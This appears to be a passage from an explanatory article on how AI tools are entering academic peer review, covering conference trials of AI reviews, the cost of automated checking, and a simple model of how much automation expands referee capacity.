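Some institutions have added AI checkers to their review process. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI-written reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who broadly found the AI reviews useful. Authors favoured them more strongly than committee members did, but were divided on whether they raised points that human reviewers had missed. The survey was voluntary and measured opinions, not how many errors the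 AI reviews caught or how much time they saved.

In economics, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced a partnership with Refine.ink to add its assessments to their journals' submission process, according to Litvak. In his test on psychology papers, Refine.ink was among the best tools at finding problems with study design, statistics and internal consistency, but among the weakest on causal inference, which is central to many empirical economics papers.

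Referees have also automated some of their work. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Other institutions have limited what they accept. Since October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv has required survey articles to pass peer review before posting them. This reduces the work for arXiv's moderators but leaves referees elsewhere to check the articles.

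### Checking by machine

AI may make refereeing cheaper, which Achim assumes won't happen. Running GPT-5.5 on all 230,322 papers that arXiv received in eight months would cost about $69,000, at 30 cents each. Writing a paper with the $15 system costs 50 times as much as checking it this way. Gemini 3 Flash costs less than half a cent a paper, but it found only half as many of Litvak's planted errors. Formal checking has also become much faster, as the Kepler and Navier–Stokes proofs show.

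Achim's model partly supports this optimism. In the model, better checking tools either increase the knowledge that referees can establish or leave it unchanged, and referees respond by offering at least as much time. Automatic checks of calculations, code and proofs would leave experts free to judge whether a paper is new and important. The model doesn't show whether tools would improve fast enough to keep up as research becomes easier to produce.

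Ma doubts that better AI will restore the balance by itself. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using weak systems however good the best ones become, and a better checker still has to examine every paper separately. Ma also argues that checking is harder to run in parallel than generating. That seems wrong about finding errors, because a company can run a thousand copies of a checker on a thousand papers at once. It fits confirming errors better, since that still often needs a person who understands the paper.

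How much automation helps therefore depends on how much human work remains. If machines do a share s of the work on each paper, the same people can cover 1/(1 − s) times as many papers. Automating three quarters of a 12-hour review leaves three hours, so the referees could handle four times as many papers. Automating 90% would let them handle ten times as many. If the number of papers then rises twentyfold, the referees fall behind again, even if the machines' share costs nothing.

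OpenAI's 722 manuscripts give a rough idea of how much formal proofs could speed up checking in mathematics, the field where machines can confirm the most. If readers could skip the 42% of main results that have a formal proof, they could cover about 1.7 times as many results in the same time. The real gain is smaller, because readers still have to check that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.
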